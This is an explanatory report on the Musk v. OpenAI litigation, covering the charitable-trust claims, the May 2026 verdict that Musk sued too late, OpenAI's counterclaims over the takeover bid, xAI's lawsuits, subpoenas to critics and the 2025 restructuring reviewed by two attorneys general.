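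Even with standing, Musk still had to prove that he had created a trust. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create one, and OpenAI said he had made that kind of gift. Musk said he had attached two conditions, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that it would be open source. The judge thought a jury could believe either side.

A written gift agreement would have settled much of this dispute. Musk instead relied on emails when he gave $38 million, which left him with a lot to prove. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* notes that disputes over a donor's intent usually involve a written agreement, and that donors can struggle to enforce their wishes even with one. The group campaigns for state laws that would let donors sue, so it has a stake in the question.

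The judge also let the fraud claim proceed and left in place one claim against Microsoft, which alleged that the company had knowingly helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties. She pointed to a 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that its researchers could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". OpenAI called the lawsuit baseless and part of a pattern of harassment, Bloomberg Government reported.

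### Who wanted control in 2017 and 2018

The order of January 2026 also made public much of the evidence on how the founders fell out. When the founders discussed how to raise more money in 2017, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever appeared to favour a for-profit affiliate. Musk later proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", which would have put it under a public company he ran. By early 2018 he wanted either that or a majority stake in a for-profit OpenAI, and the others refused.

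Musk says he gave his money on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit. But OpenAI argued, as a central part of its defence, that he had accepted a for-profit structure as long as he controlled it, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Even Musk's own damages expert relied on a 2017 table of possible shareholdings in which Musk was to have a stake.

But the record is mixed. The judge noted that Musk had insisted during the talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". On 20 September 2017, Musk told the others to start something on their own "or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding them until they committed to stay. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman sent similar assurances through Zilis.

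Brockman's private notes are the most damaging evidence against OpenAI. In September 2017 he called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. On 6 November, after he and Altman had assured Musk of their commitment to the nonprofit, he wrote that he and Sutskever really wanted a "b-corp", a kind of for-profit company with a social purpose. He added that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him.

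Both sides can draw on this material. Musk was evidently willing to give up the nonprofit structure if he controlled what replaced it, and Brockman was evidently willing to let Musk believe in the structure while doubting it himself. If Musk had won on timing, the jury would have had to decide whether his willingness to bargain in 2017 and 2018 meant that he had never imposed a condition on his gifts.

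### What the jury could hear

On 25 March 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided which evidence to admit, and some of its rulings helped Musk. OpenAI's witnesses could say that they had negotiated the restructuring with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but not that neither had objected to it. The judge reasoned that nobody from either office would be there to answer questions. She also barred OpenAI from telling the jury that a prominent law firm had independently investigated Altman's dismissal in 2023.

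She gave OpenAI more room to question Musk's motives. Besides the bid, its lawyers could ask about competition between xAI and OpenAI and about his relationship with Zilis, who had carried messages between him and the company. They could also raise his political activities, to the extent that he had tried to use political power to harm competitors.

The judge limited testimony about AI risk, which matters to anyone who hoped the trial would test OpenAI's commitment to safety. Musk's expert was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for almost fifty years. The judge let him testify that AI is a transformative technology, that it carries substantial risks unless people learn to understand and control it, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence despite those risks. She excluded his opinion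 that the risks could become catastrophic. Russell had supported that opinion with other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction, which he did not adopt as his own, and she thought the estimates would prejudice the jury more than inform it.

During the trial, the judge told Musk's lawyers that existential risk was outside the case, and she cut Musk off when he raised it. Musk had chosen to sue over promises about money and corporate form, so a jury could decide whether OpenAI's leaders had kept them without deciding how dangerous its models were. Russell had not offered an opinion on OpenAI's own safety practices.

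### The trial and what Musk asked for

The trial lasted three weeks. By the end, the jury had two claims to consider against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit). It also had to consider a claim that Microsoft had helped.

Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from leadership and unwind the restructuring. He also wanted the defendants to hand over their gains, and in April 2026 he asked that any money go to OpenAI's charity. That made it harder to accuse him of suing to enrich himself, but he could still be accused of suing as a competitor, because xAI would have benefited from the upheaval at OpenAI whoever received the money.

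The Decoder put Musk's demand at up to $134 billion, while Capital Brief reported more than $180 billion. The gap probably comes from how his expert, C. Paul Wazzan, calculated the claim. Wazzan attributed 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk, based on Musk's share of the early funding, the stake proposed for him in 2017, his stake in xAI and his nonfinancial contributions. He then used that percentage to calculate what OpenAI and Microsoft had wrongly gained, rather than adding up losses. A more recent valuation would therefore give a larger total, since OpenAI's reported valuation rose by about 70% between January and May 2026. The figure could also change depending on how Microsoft's gains are counted, since the defendants complained that Wazzan had counted some of the money twice.

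The judge allowed Wazzan to testify, leaving the jury to decide how much weight to give his method. The method has obvious weaknesses, since donors do not normally acquire a share in a charity's later success and one of Wazzan's four factors was Musk's stake in a different company.

Musk testified first. As evidence that his gifts came with conditions, he cited 2015 text messages in which Altman asked him for $30 million over five years, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk had replied, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical." The reply shows that he cared about how OpenAI would be run, but it doesn't show what he and Altman agreed to.

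Because so little was in writing, the closing arguments focused on who was believable. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jurors that if they did not trust Altman, the defendants could not win. OpenAI's lawyer answered that no document and no other witness supported Musk's account, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft's lawyer suggested that the company had little to do with the dispute.

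### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted their finding the same day and dismissed his claims. The Decoder reported that the verdict form shows the jurors answered only the questions about timing, so they did not decide whether Musk had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had breached it.

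The jury was advisory, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains, so the decision formally belonged to the judge. Federal judges can use such a jury when a plaintiff asks for remedies that judges ordinarily decide alone, such as enforcing a trust. Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected the verdict, but she said so much evidence supported it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", Fortune (2026) reported.

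In January the judge had already indicated that she would probably have the jury decide the question of dates first, according to The Republic (2026).

Musk had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, counted from when he discovered the wrong or had reason to discover it. Based on the day he filed in federal court, the cut-off dates were 5 August 2021 for the trust claim and 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment. He added Microsoft to the case later, and the cut-off for the claim against it was 14 November 2021, according to The American Bazaar (2026). A claim was too late if Musk knew enough before its cut-off date.

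The January order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists what Musk had known. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. Musk did not comment on either document, but when the press reported the news, he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. Microsoft announced its $1 billion investment that July. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

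Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden how far it was going. Altman had told him that investors in the subsidiary should "never expect a profit". There was no evidence that Altman had also told him how high the cap on profits was, or told him that OpenAI had moved substantially all its intellectual property out of the charity. Musk said he understood what had happened only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion.

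That explains reasonably well why Musk became angrier in 2023, but less well why he could not have sued earlier. The limitations period starts once a plaintiff knows enough to make him look into a wrong, even if he does not yet know its full extent. Musk had testified that he began to suspect he was "being swindled" as early as 2017. In January the judge had been willing to let a jury decide whether later reassurances had eased his suspicions, but by September 2020 Musk was complaining about the result in public.

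Musk's theory of the case made the problem worse. The stricter the condition he claimed to have placed on his gifts, the more clearly OpenAI had broken it by creating a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. He could have argued for a looser condition that allowed a capped-profit subsidiary but not a company dominated by Microsoft. The breach would then have come later. But nobody had written down any condition, and a court would have found this more complicated one even harder to infer from a few emails.

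Donors are likely to face such delays in suing. Musk had left the board in 2018 and had no right to inspect OpenAI's accounts, so he learned of its plans mostly from the news and from what Altman chose to send him. Yet the news reports were enough to start the limitations period.

### The appeal

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He argued that neither the judge nor the jury had ruled on the merits, and that the outcome would set "a precedent to loot charities". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also accused the judge of using the jury as a "fig leaf".

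Musk is right that nobody decided the merits, but that is no ground for reversal, because a time limit bars late claims whether or not they are good. His complaint that the jury was a fig leaf is also hard to follow. A judge who uses an advisory jury is still responsible for the decision, and this judge said openly that she agreed with the jury.

Appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact, such as the finding on when Musk had reason to know of the alleged breach. The judge suggested that this would make an appeal difficult. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse, said it was "a very rare circumstance" for such a finding to be open to appeal, according to Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*. Musk would have a better chance if he could show that the judge made a mistake of law, for example in telling the jury what counts as having reason to know. Even then he would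 probably win only a new trial, and OpenAI could ask the appeal court to reconsider whether a donor has standing to sue.

Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that by 26 May 2026 Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case in the trial court. That phase would cover the antitrust claims the judge had set aside in 2025 and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk. These unresolved claims complicate the timing of the appeal, because a party normally can't appeal until the trial court has decided the whole case, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on the part she has finished.

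## OpenAI's counterclaims, the xAI suits and the legal limits on both tactics

OpenAI's counterclaim that Musk broke the law by bidding for it is among those the 2026 trial left unresolved. Companies may generally bid for a competitor or sue one, and wanting to hurt the competitor does not make either act illegal. Courts may object when the bid or lawsuit is a pretence, because the bidder never meant to buy or the plaintiff had no realistic hope of winning, but this is hard to prove. By late 2026 OpenAI had defeated Musk's main claims and one of xAI's lawsuits, but no court had found that he broke the law by bringing them or making the bid.

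### OpenAI's case against the bid

OpenAI filed its counterclaims against Musk and xAI on 9 April 2025, two months after the bid. It called the offer a sham, meaning that the bidders had no real intention or means of completing it. OpenAI pointed out that Toberoff had enclosed no evidence of financing for a purchase of nearly $100 billion. He had said the price was based partly on OpenAI's financial projections, but OpenAI said it had never published any or given them to the investors he named. Several of those investors also had large stakes in Musk's other companies, which gave them a reason to do him a favour.

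OpenAI alleges that Ron Baron, whose firm Baron Capital was one of the seven named buyers, admitted on CNBC that he had done very little work on the bid and had committed only $5 million, about 0.005% of the price. He allegedly also suggested that the point was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI and obtain "discovery", the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents. If Baron meant that Musk wanted OpenAI's secrets and not its business, his remark is strong evidence that the bid was a sham. But he may have been clumsily describing the inspection that any buyer would want before paying. His small commitment is also little evidence of what the other buyers had promised.

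OpenAI also alleged that the price was a joke referring to 974 Praf, a character in Iain Banks's science fiction novel *Look to Windward*. Musk has named SpaceX's drone ships, the floating platforms on which its rockets land, after spacecraft in Banks's books. This is the weakest of the allegations, because the exact offer was $97.375 billion, which gives the digits 974 only after rounding, and OpenAI's source for the connection was a newspaper commentary. A buyer can also choose a price as a joke and still pay it. Musk offered $54.20 a share for Twitter in 2022, which many people took as a reference to cannabis, and he completed the purchase at that price.

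OpenAI's complaint about publicity is more substantial. It alleged that Toberoff gave the letter of intent to the Wall Street Journal before OpenAI's board received it, and then announced that the buyers would match or exceed any higher offer. OpenAI was raising money at the time and discussing its restructuring with the two attorneys general. Its directors had to review the bid formally, which required paid legal and financial analysis and took up senior staff's time.

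OpenAI based two legal claims on these facts. The first was under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI argued that the bid was unfair because it was meant to weaken a competitor, and fraudulent because it misled the public about what Musk wanted. The second was for interference with prospective economic advantage, which means wrongfully disrupting someone's business relationships, here OpenAI's relationships with investors, employees and customers.

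The claims offer different remedies. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can order a defendant to stop and to give back what he took, but it cannot award damages. Musk had taken no money from OpenAI, so OpenAI could realistically hope only for an injunction against further bids of this kind. The interference claim allows damages, including punitive ones, but it requires conduct that is wrongful for a reason other than the interference itself. The reason OpenAI gave was the violation of the Unfair Competition Law, so if that claim fails, the interference claim probably fails too.

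OpenAI may also have trouble showing how the bid hurt it. It quoted commentators who had quickly called the offer a spoiler, and said that it had itself recognised the bid as a feint. This helps to show that the bid was a sham, but makes it harder to argue that the bid deceived people. OpenAI named no investor who had withdrawn, and claimed only that the bid "may ultimately raise" its cost of capital. On 31 March 2025, nine days before filing its counterclaims, it had announced that it was raising $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. The money it spent on advisers is a more definite loss, but a small one for a company of its size.

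The counterclaims list many more grievances. OpenAI alleged that Musk had called for a six-month halt to the most advanced AI development in March 2023 while secretly setting up xAI. That spring his lawyer demanded confidential records from OpenAI and, when OpenAI asked for the usual restrictions on their use, said it would "regret this conversation". Musk withdrew his first lawsuit the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it. In early 2025, according to OpenAI, he privately urged investors to stay out of Stargate, its data centre venture with Oracle and SoftBank.

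OpenAI used this history mainly to argue that Musk would act against it again unless a judge stopped him. It based both legal claims on the bid alone, which was sensible because American law protects lawsuits and appeals to government much more strongly than commercial offers. It also had a rough precedent in the software company PeopleSoft, which sued Oracle on similar grounds in 2003 over an unwanted takeover bid.

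### Musk's defence and the August 2025 ruling

In April 2025, Toberoff replied to the counterclaims that if OpenAI's board had genuinely considered the bid, it would have seen how serious it was. He also found it telling that OpenAI regarded having to pay fair market value as interference with its business. The second point has some force, because if the nonprofit's assets were underpriced, part of the harm OpenAI complained of was the cost of paying the charity a fair price.

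Musk invoked California's litigation privilege, which shields people from most civil claims over what they say in or for a lawsuit. If a woman sues her business partner and falsely writes in her complaint that he stole from the firm, he cannot sue her for defamation over that sentence. The privilege exists so that people can bring their disputes to court without fear of a second lawsuit. It does not generally cover what she tells a television reporter, because persuading the public is not part of trying a case. A California appeal court made this distinction in 1996 in *Rothman v. Jackson*, a dispute over what Michael Jackson's representatives had said to the press.

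The bid was unusually closely tied to the lawsuit. Musk's litigation lawyer had sent it, and within two days both sides were arguing about it in court papers. Reuters reported that OpenAI said Musk's motion to dismiss its counterclaims had "no grounding in facts" and asked for them to be included in the expedited trial rather than put on hold.

On 12 August 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss OpenAI's counterclaims for unfair competition and interference (Swift, *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*, 2025). She ruled that the litigation privilege did not cover Musk's publicity for the bid because it was too far removed from courtroom advocacy (Mealey's, *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says*, 2025). In the same order she dismissed the racketeering claims that Musk had rewritten after their first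 dismissal, and The American Bazaar quoted her as denying him another chance to amend them.

The judge refused to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims against Musk, but did not find that the allegations were true or that his takeover bid was a sham. BNN Bloomberg's *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025) correctly described Musk as having to face claims of a "years-long harassment campaign", but some headlines made the ruling sound larger than it was.

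Still, the ruling matters for anyone planning a bid meant to set a price. Musk's associates said the offer was meant to give the attorneys general a figure to consider. He could have sent it to them and to OpenAI's directors without telling a newspaper, and California's privilege also covers communications with public officials. A private offer would have been legally safer, and the officials could still have weighed it. But it would not have unsettled OpenAI's investors, and a jury might reasonably ask why Musk's side chose publicity.

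The jury that heard Musk's claims in spring 2026 did not consider OpenAI's counterclaims, so they were still undecided after the verdict. By 1 July Judge Gonzalez Rogers had appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, as mediator. He is to mediate the counterclaims, Musk's antitrust claims and everything else without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026).

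In August Musk answered all 127 paragraphs of the counterclaims. MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026) reports that he denied having been "incensed" when he fell out with his co-founders. More importantly, he raised the defence of unclean hands, which lets a court refuse an injunction to a party that has itself behaved badly in the same matter. The time limits that defeated Musk's claims do not generally apply to defences, so he may get another chance to argue that OpenAI betrayed its founding promises, a question the jury never decided.

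OpenAI has less reason to pursue its counterclaims than it had in 2025. It has finished its restructuring, and an injunction against another bid for the nonprofit's assets would do little unless someone planned one. The counterclaims may now be most useful to OpenAI as a concession in a settlement.

### Why the federal rule on tender offers does not fit

Federal securities law specifically prohibits false announcements of tender offers, which are public offers to buy shares from a company's shareholders, usually at a price above the market. Under Rule 14e-8, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1999, a bidder commits fraud by announcing a planned tender offer if it does not intend to start the offer within a reasonable time and complete it, if it intends the announcement to manipulate a share price, or if it does not reasonably believe it will have the means to pay.

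Breaking the rule can lead to a criminal conviction. In November 2023 a firm controlled by Jonathan Larmore, a property investor, announced that it would offer $9 a share, many times the market price, for a large block of stock in the office company WeWork. Larmore had bought options that would have paid off if the stock jumped. A federal jury in New York convicted him of tender offer fraud and securities fraud in 2024.

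OpenAI did not accuse Musk of breaking the rule, although it doubted both his intention to buy and his means of paying, which is what the rule on its face describes. The rule covers only tender offers, and Musk's group did not make one. OpenAI's nonprofit has no shares, and the group proposed to negotiate with its directors to buy the charity's assets. The SEC's general ban on fraud, Rule 10b-5, would also have been hard to apply, because it covers deception connected with buying or selling securities.

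The difference exists because a false tender offer cheats people who buy or sell at the wrong price before the truth comes out. When the target is a charity, only the directors can accept, and they can ask for proof of funds before deciding. An attorney general who receives a suspicious figure can also ask for proof. OpenAI brought its claims under state law, which covers the remaining damage, such as lost time or nervous investors in a subsidiary.

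Rule 14e-8 could apply, however, if a bidder publicly offered to buy shares in OpenAI's operating company from its employees and investors, because the rule also covers companies not listed on an exchange. A bidder without the money would then risk an SEC investigation as well as a countersuit.

### When a lawsuit is a sham

Lawsuits have stronger protection because the First Amendment guarantees a right to petition the government, and the courts are part of the government. The main rule, the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, is named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s. In the first, truck operators accused railroads of running a deceptive publicity campaign to get laws passed that would hurt trucking. The court held in 1961 that antitrust law did not forbid the campaign, even if the railroads' only aim was to destroy their competitors. In 1972 the court confirmed that this protection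 also covers lawsuits.

The protection does not cover sham lawsuits, which the Supreme Court defined in 1993 in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures*. Columbia and other studios had sued a hotel company for copyright infringement because it rented films on videodisc to guests to watch in their rooms. The hotel company said the suit's real purpose was to suppress competition. The studios lost the copyright claim, but the Supreme Court held that their suit was not a sham, because they had reasonable grounds for bringing it.

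The court's test has two parts. First, the lawsuit must be objectively baseless, meaning that "no reasonable litigant could realistically expect success on the merits". A court may consider the plaintiff's motive only if the suit meets that standard, and it then asks whether he was using the process of litigation, rather than its outcome, to hurt a competitor. A plaintiff who sues purely out of spite is therefore protected if his suit is not objectively baseless.

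This test almost certainly protects Musk's main lawsuit. The judge called his charitable trust claim a "toss-up" in March 2025 and sent it to a jury in January 2026. Under the test, it doesn't matter that he lost, or that he would have been glad to see xAI overtake OpenAI in the meantime.

Courts can apply a different test to a long series of lawsuits. The Ninth Circuit asks whether a company has a policy of suing a competitor without regard to the merits. In a 1994 case, it found no such policy behind 29 legal actions by a group of unions, because 15 had succeeded. Musk and his companies brought four lawsuits against OpenAI between February 2024 and September 2025. OpenAI (2025) listed them in its answer to the latest one, which it called "a new chapter, with new meritless theories". But four is a short series, and the courts thought parts of two of the lawsuits deserved a trial.

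It is less clear whether the doctrine could protect the takeover bid. Musk could argue that the offer petitioned the attorneys general, since he wanted them to consider the price. The Supreme Court rejected a comparable argument in 1988, in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*. Makers of steel conduit had packed a meeting of a private standards body to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code that many governments adopted. The court held that hoping to influence governments did not give them immunity for their conduct in a private forum. An offer to a private board looks more like that conduct than like a letter to an official.

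### xAI's trade-secret suit

xAI's lawsuit over trade secrets comes closest to the line. xAI sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco in September 2025, accusing it of hiring away employees and encouraging them to take confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint on 24 February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), she wrote that xAI did "not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" but only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time.

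The judge gave xAI three weeks to write a better complaint. xAI asked for six months to investigate, and OpenAI objected that this was an attempt to "bully" former employees. She refused the request, saying xAI should have investigated the facts before it sued (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

Judge Lin also rejected the second version, dismissing the case for good on 15 June 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reported that she found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, to misappropriate trade secrets. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI also had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from any of the others.

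Whether this makes the suit a sham depends on what xAI could reasonably have believed when it filed. Its request for another six months to find evidence counts against it, since a company with good evidence would not normally need the time. In its favour, xAI had grounds for concern about Li, whom it was suing separately, and might reasonably have suspected OpenAI, which Li had intended to join. The judge also let xAI try again after the first dismissal, which she need not have done if the case was plainly hopeless. A court would probably call the lawsuit weak rather than baseless, though the point is arguable.

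OpenAI chose a less expensive remedy than an antitrust claim. In July 2026 it asked the judge to make xAI pay $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. Each side in an American lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers, but federal and California trade-secret laws let a judge order the plaintiff to pay the defendant's fees if the plaintiff sued in bad faith. California courts look for a claim without real support and an improper motive for bringing it, much like the Supreme Court's sham test.

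Even a full fee award would do little to deter a company as well funded as xAI. It would cover the defendant's legal fees but not the other burdens of being sued, such as the hours engineers spend answering questions about their former employer.

Musk is not alone in using this kind of lawsuit. Stanciuc noted that Apple had also sued OpenAI over trade secrets, days before OpenAI asked for its fees. Competing technology companies often hire each other's staff, and some trade-secret disputes between them are genuine.

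### The antitrust suit in Texas

X Corp., which runs Musk's social network, and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Texas on 25 August 2025. They claimed that Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system stifled innovation and harmed consumers, and they asked for billions of dollars in damages (Bloomberg Law, *Elon Musk Taps Two Boutique Law Firms for Apple, OpenAI Battle*, 2025). Such an arrangement could in principle break antitrust law if it shut other chatbots out of a market they needed to reach.

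This lawsuit has gone better for Musk. Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss it in November 2025, although he gave no reasons in his order (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition*, 2025). An unexplained refusal is only modest evidence that the claim is good, but it makes it very difficult for OpenAI to argue that no reasonable litigant could have expected to succeed.

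In a February 2026 brief, OpenAI (2026) accused Musk's companies of using disappearing messages and failing to preserve communications about xAI's business and competition in the AI market. It asked the court to forbid further loss of evidence. If true, the accusation could damage the companies' case at trial, but it does not directly affect whether they had grounds to sue.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs resolved their claims against Apple and continued against OpenAI alone, Katz (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*. OpenAI made an emergency request to see the settlement, arguing that the terms might undermine the plaintiffs' remaining case, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. The argument was sensible on its face, since Apple was one of the two parties to the arrangement that the plaintiffs called illegal.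 But the court found the settlement irrelevant, Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reports. The terms are secret, so Apple may have settled because it thought the claim was strong, or only because it wanted to avoid a trial.

A jury in Fort Worth is due to hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to the report *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* by 凤凰网 (2026). OpenAI has hired Gary Bornstein, a head of litigation at the law firm Cravath, to lead its defence. He is also the lead lawyer for the game developer Epic in its long fight with Apple over the App Store.

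The plaintiffs seek no governance change in either lawsuit. xAI's trade-secret claims concerned confidential information, and the Texas case is about money and access to iPhone users. A complete victory in either would leave OpenAI's nonprofit, board and corporate form unchanged. But xAI and X Corp. brought both suits in the two months before OpenAI completed its restructuring, when extra legal risk was particularly unwelcome. The suits fit the economists' idea of raising rivals' costs, in which a firm benefits from making a competitor's business more expensive or slower, even if the tactic earns it nothing directly. The timing could be a coincidence, though, and the Texas plaintiffs have an obvious commercial interest in winning.

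### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A party to a lawsuit can also subpoena documents from people who are not part of it. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofit groups that had criticised its restructuring. NBC News counted at least seven that October.

The best-known recipient of an OpenAI subpoena was Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. Calvin wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had brought it to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, a state AI safety bill that Encode had helped sponsor. Calvin denied that Musk was behind Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

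Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog for AI companies. He said OpenAI had asked him for records of his group's contacts with journalists, congressional offices, former employees and others about the restructuring. He added that if OpenAI had only wanted to know whether Musk was funding him, he would gladly have said no.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Calvin had left out important context. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's request for an injunction, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups that had taken his side and whether they were coordinating with him. Kwon described subpoenas as a normal part of litigation. But Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the episode did not look good, and acknowledged that he might be risking his career by saying so.

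Kwon's explanation fits some of the requests better than others. OpenAI had accused Musk of running a coordinated campaign against it, so evidence that he was secretly paying its critics would have been relevant. A group that files a brief in a lawsuit can also expect questions about its ties to the parties. Encode's messages about SB 53 have a much less obvious connection to a takeover bid or to Musk's donations.

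Judges can protect outsiders from demands like these by narrowing or cancelling a subpoena that is irrelevant or too burdensome. The Ninth Circuit held in 2010, in a dispute over California's ban on same-sex marriage, that the First Amendment can also protect a campaign's internal messages if disclosing them would discourage people from taking part in politics. The party seeking the messages then has to show that they are highly relevant and that it cannot get the information elsewhere. But the group needs a lawyer to make these arguments, which is a serious expense for an organisation with a handful of employees, whether or not OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone.

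## OpenAI's restructuring under two attorneys general, 2025

While Musk and OpenAI fought in court, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, were deciding whether to let OpenAI restructure. OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. By October 2025, when both officials agreed not to object, OpenAI had decided to leave the nonprofit in control and give it shares worth more than four times the $30 billion the press had reported in January. Musk's bid and lawsuit may have contributed to this result, but many other people were also pressing the officials, some since before his bid.

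### Other campaigns against the plan

Meta wrote to Bonta on 12 December 2024, urging him to block the conversion, according to Reuters' *Meta urges California attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming for-profit* (2024). Meta argued that the conversion would set a dangerous precedent by letting start-ups enjoy the advantages of nonprofit status until they were about to make money. This is a fair point about charities, although Meta competes with OpenAI and would have gained from a delay.

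In October 2024, four months before Musk's group offered a price for control of OpenAI, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was already arguing that the nonprofit deserved payment for it. Weissman, who had no competing product to sell, estimated that the premium for control was worth at least $30 billion. In January he told The Markup (2025) that he wanted Bonta to investigate how much a for-profit OpenAI would have to pay.

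On 9 April 2025 a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups petitioned Bonta to stop the restructuring, have OpenAI's charitable assets properly valued and transfer them to charities independent of the company. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* quotes their complaint that OpenAI had allowed those assets "to be diverted for private profit". About two weeks later, former OpenAI employees and others published an open letter. According to Fortune, the former employees were more concerned about the nonprofit's mission, whereas the earlier petition had focused on getting it fair market value.

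Bonta's office refused on 14 April to let Musk sue on the state's behalf. MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) quotes the reasons. Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote that the request did not serve the public interest and that it appeared "Musk seeks the charitable assets for his own use". She noted that someone who sues for the state generally has no personal stake in the outcome.

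Musk's lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood the bid, since Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if it kept its nonprofit structure, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). In June Noble declined to reconsider, adding that she was answering only "as a courtesy" (MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025)). Musk's two tactics conflicted, because he needed the attorney general to see him as a donor protecting a charity whose assets he had recently tried to buy.

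### SoftBank's deadline

Waiting too long for the attorneys general could have lost OpenAI up to $20 billion in investment from SoftBank. On 31 March 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion, of which it planned to pass up to $10 billion on to other investors. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out a first payment of $10 billion in April and a second of up to $30 billion in December. The second payment would fall to $10 billion if OpenAI did not complete a recapitalisation, meaning a reorganisation of its ownership stakes, by the end of 2025 or, in certain circumstances, early 2026.

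Missing the deadline could therefore cost OpenAI $20 billion, half the investment. Reuters' *OpenAI must complete for-profit transition by year-end to raise full $40 billion* (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously had two years to convert. The shorter deadline gave the two attorneys general more leverage, because a long review could cost OpenAI billions and their offices very little.

SoftBank's announcement required OpenAI to recapitalise its "economic waterfall", the rules for dividing profits between its investors and the nonprofit, but did not require the nonprofit to give up control. OpenAI could therefore leave the nonprofit in control to satisfy the officials and still receive SoftBank's money, as long as it replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares.

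### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control and become a large shareholder, and that the business would still become a public benefit corporation (PBC). Altman told employees that the caps on profit had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate the development of artificial general intelligence, but not now that there were many strong competitors. SoftBank accepted the new plan. Altman said it had reaffirmed its commitment to invest up to $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025).

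Altman and OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board decided to keep the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice later put it more strongly, attributing the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

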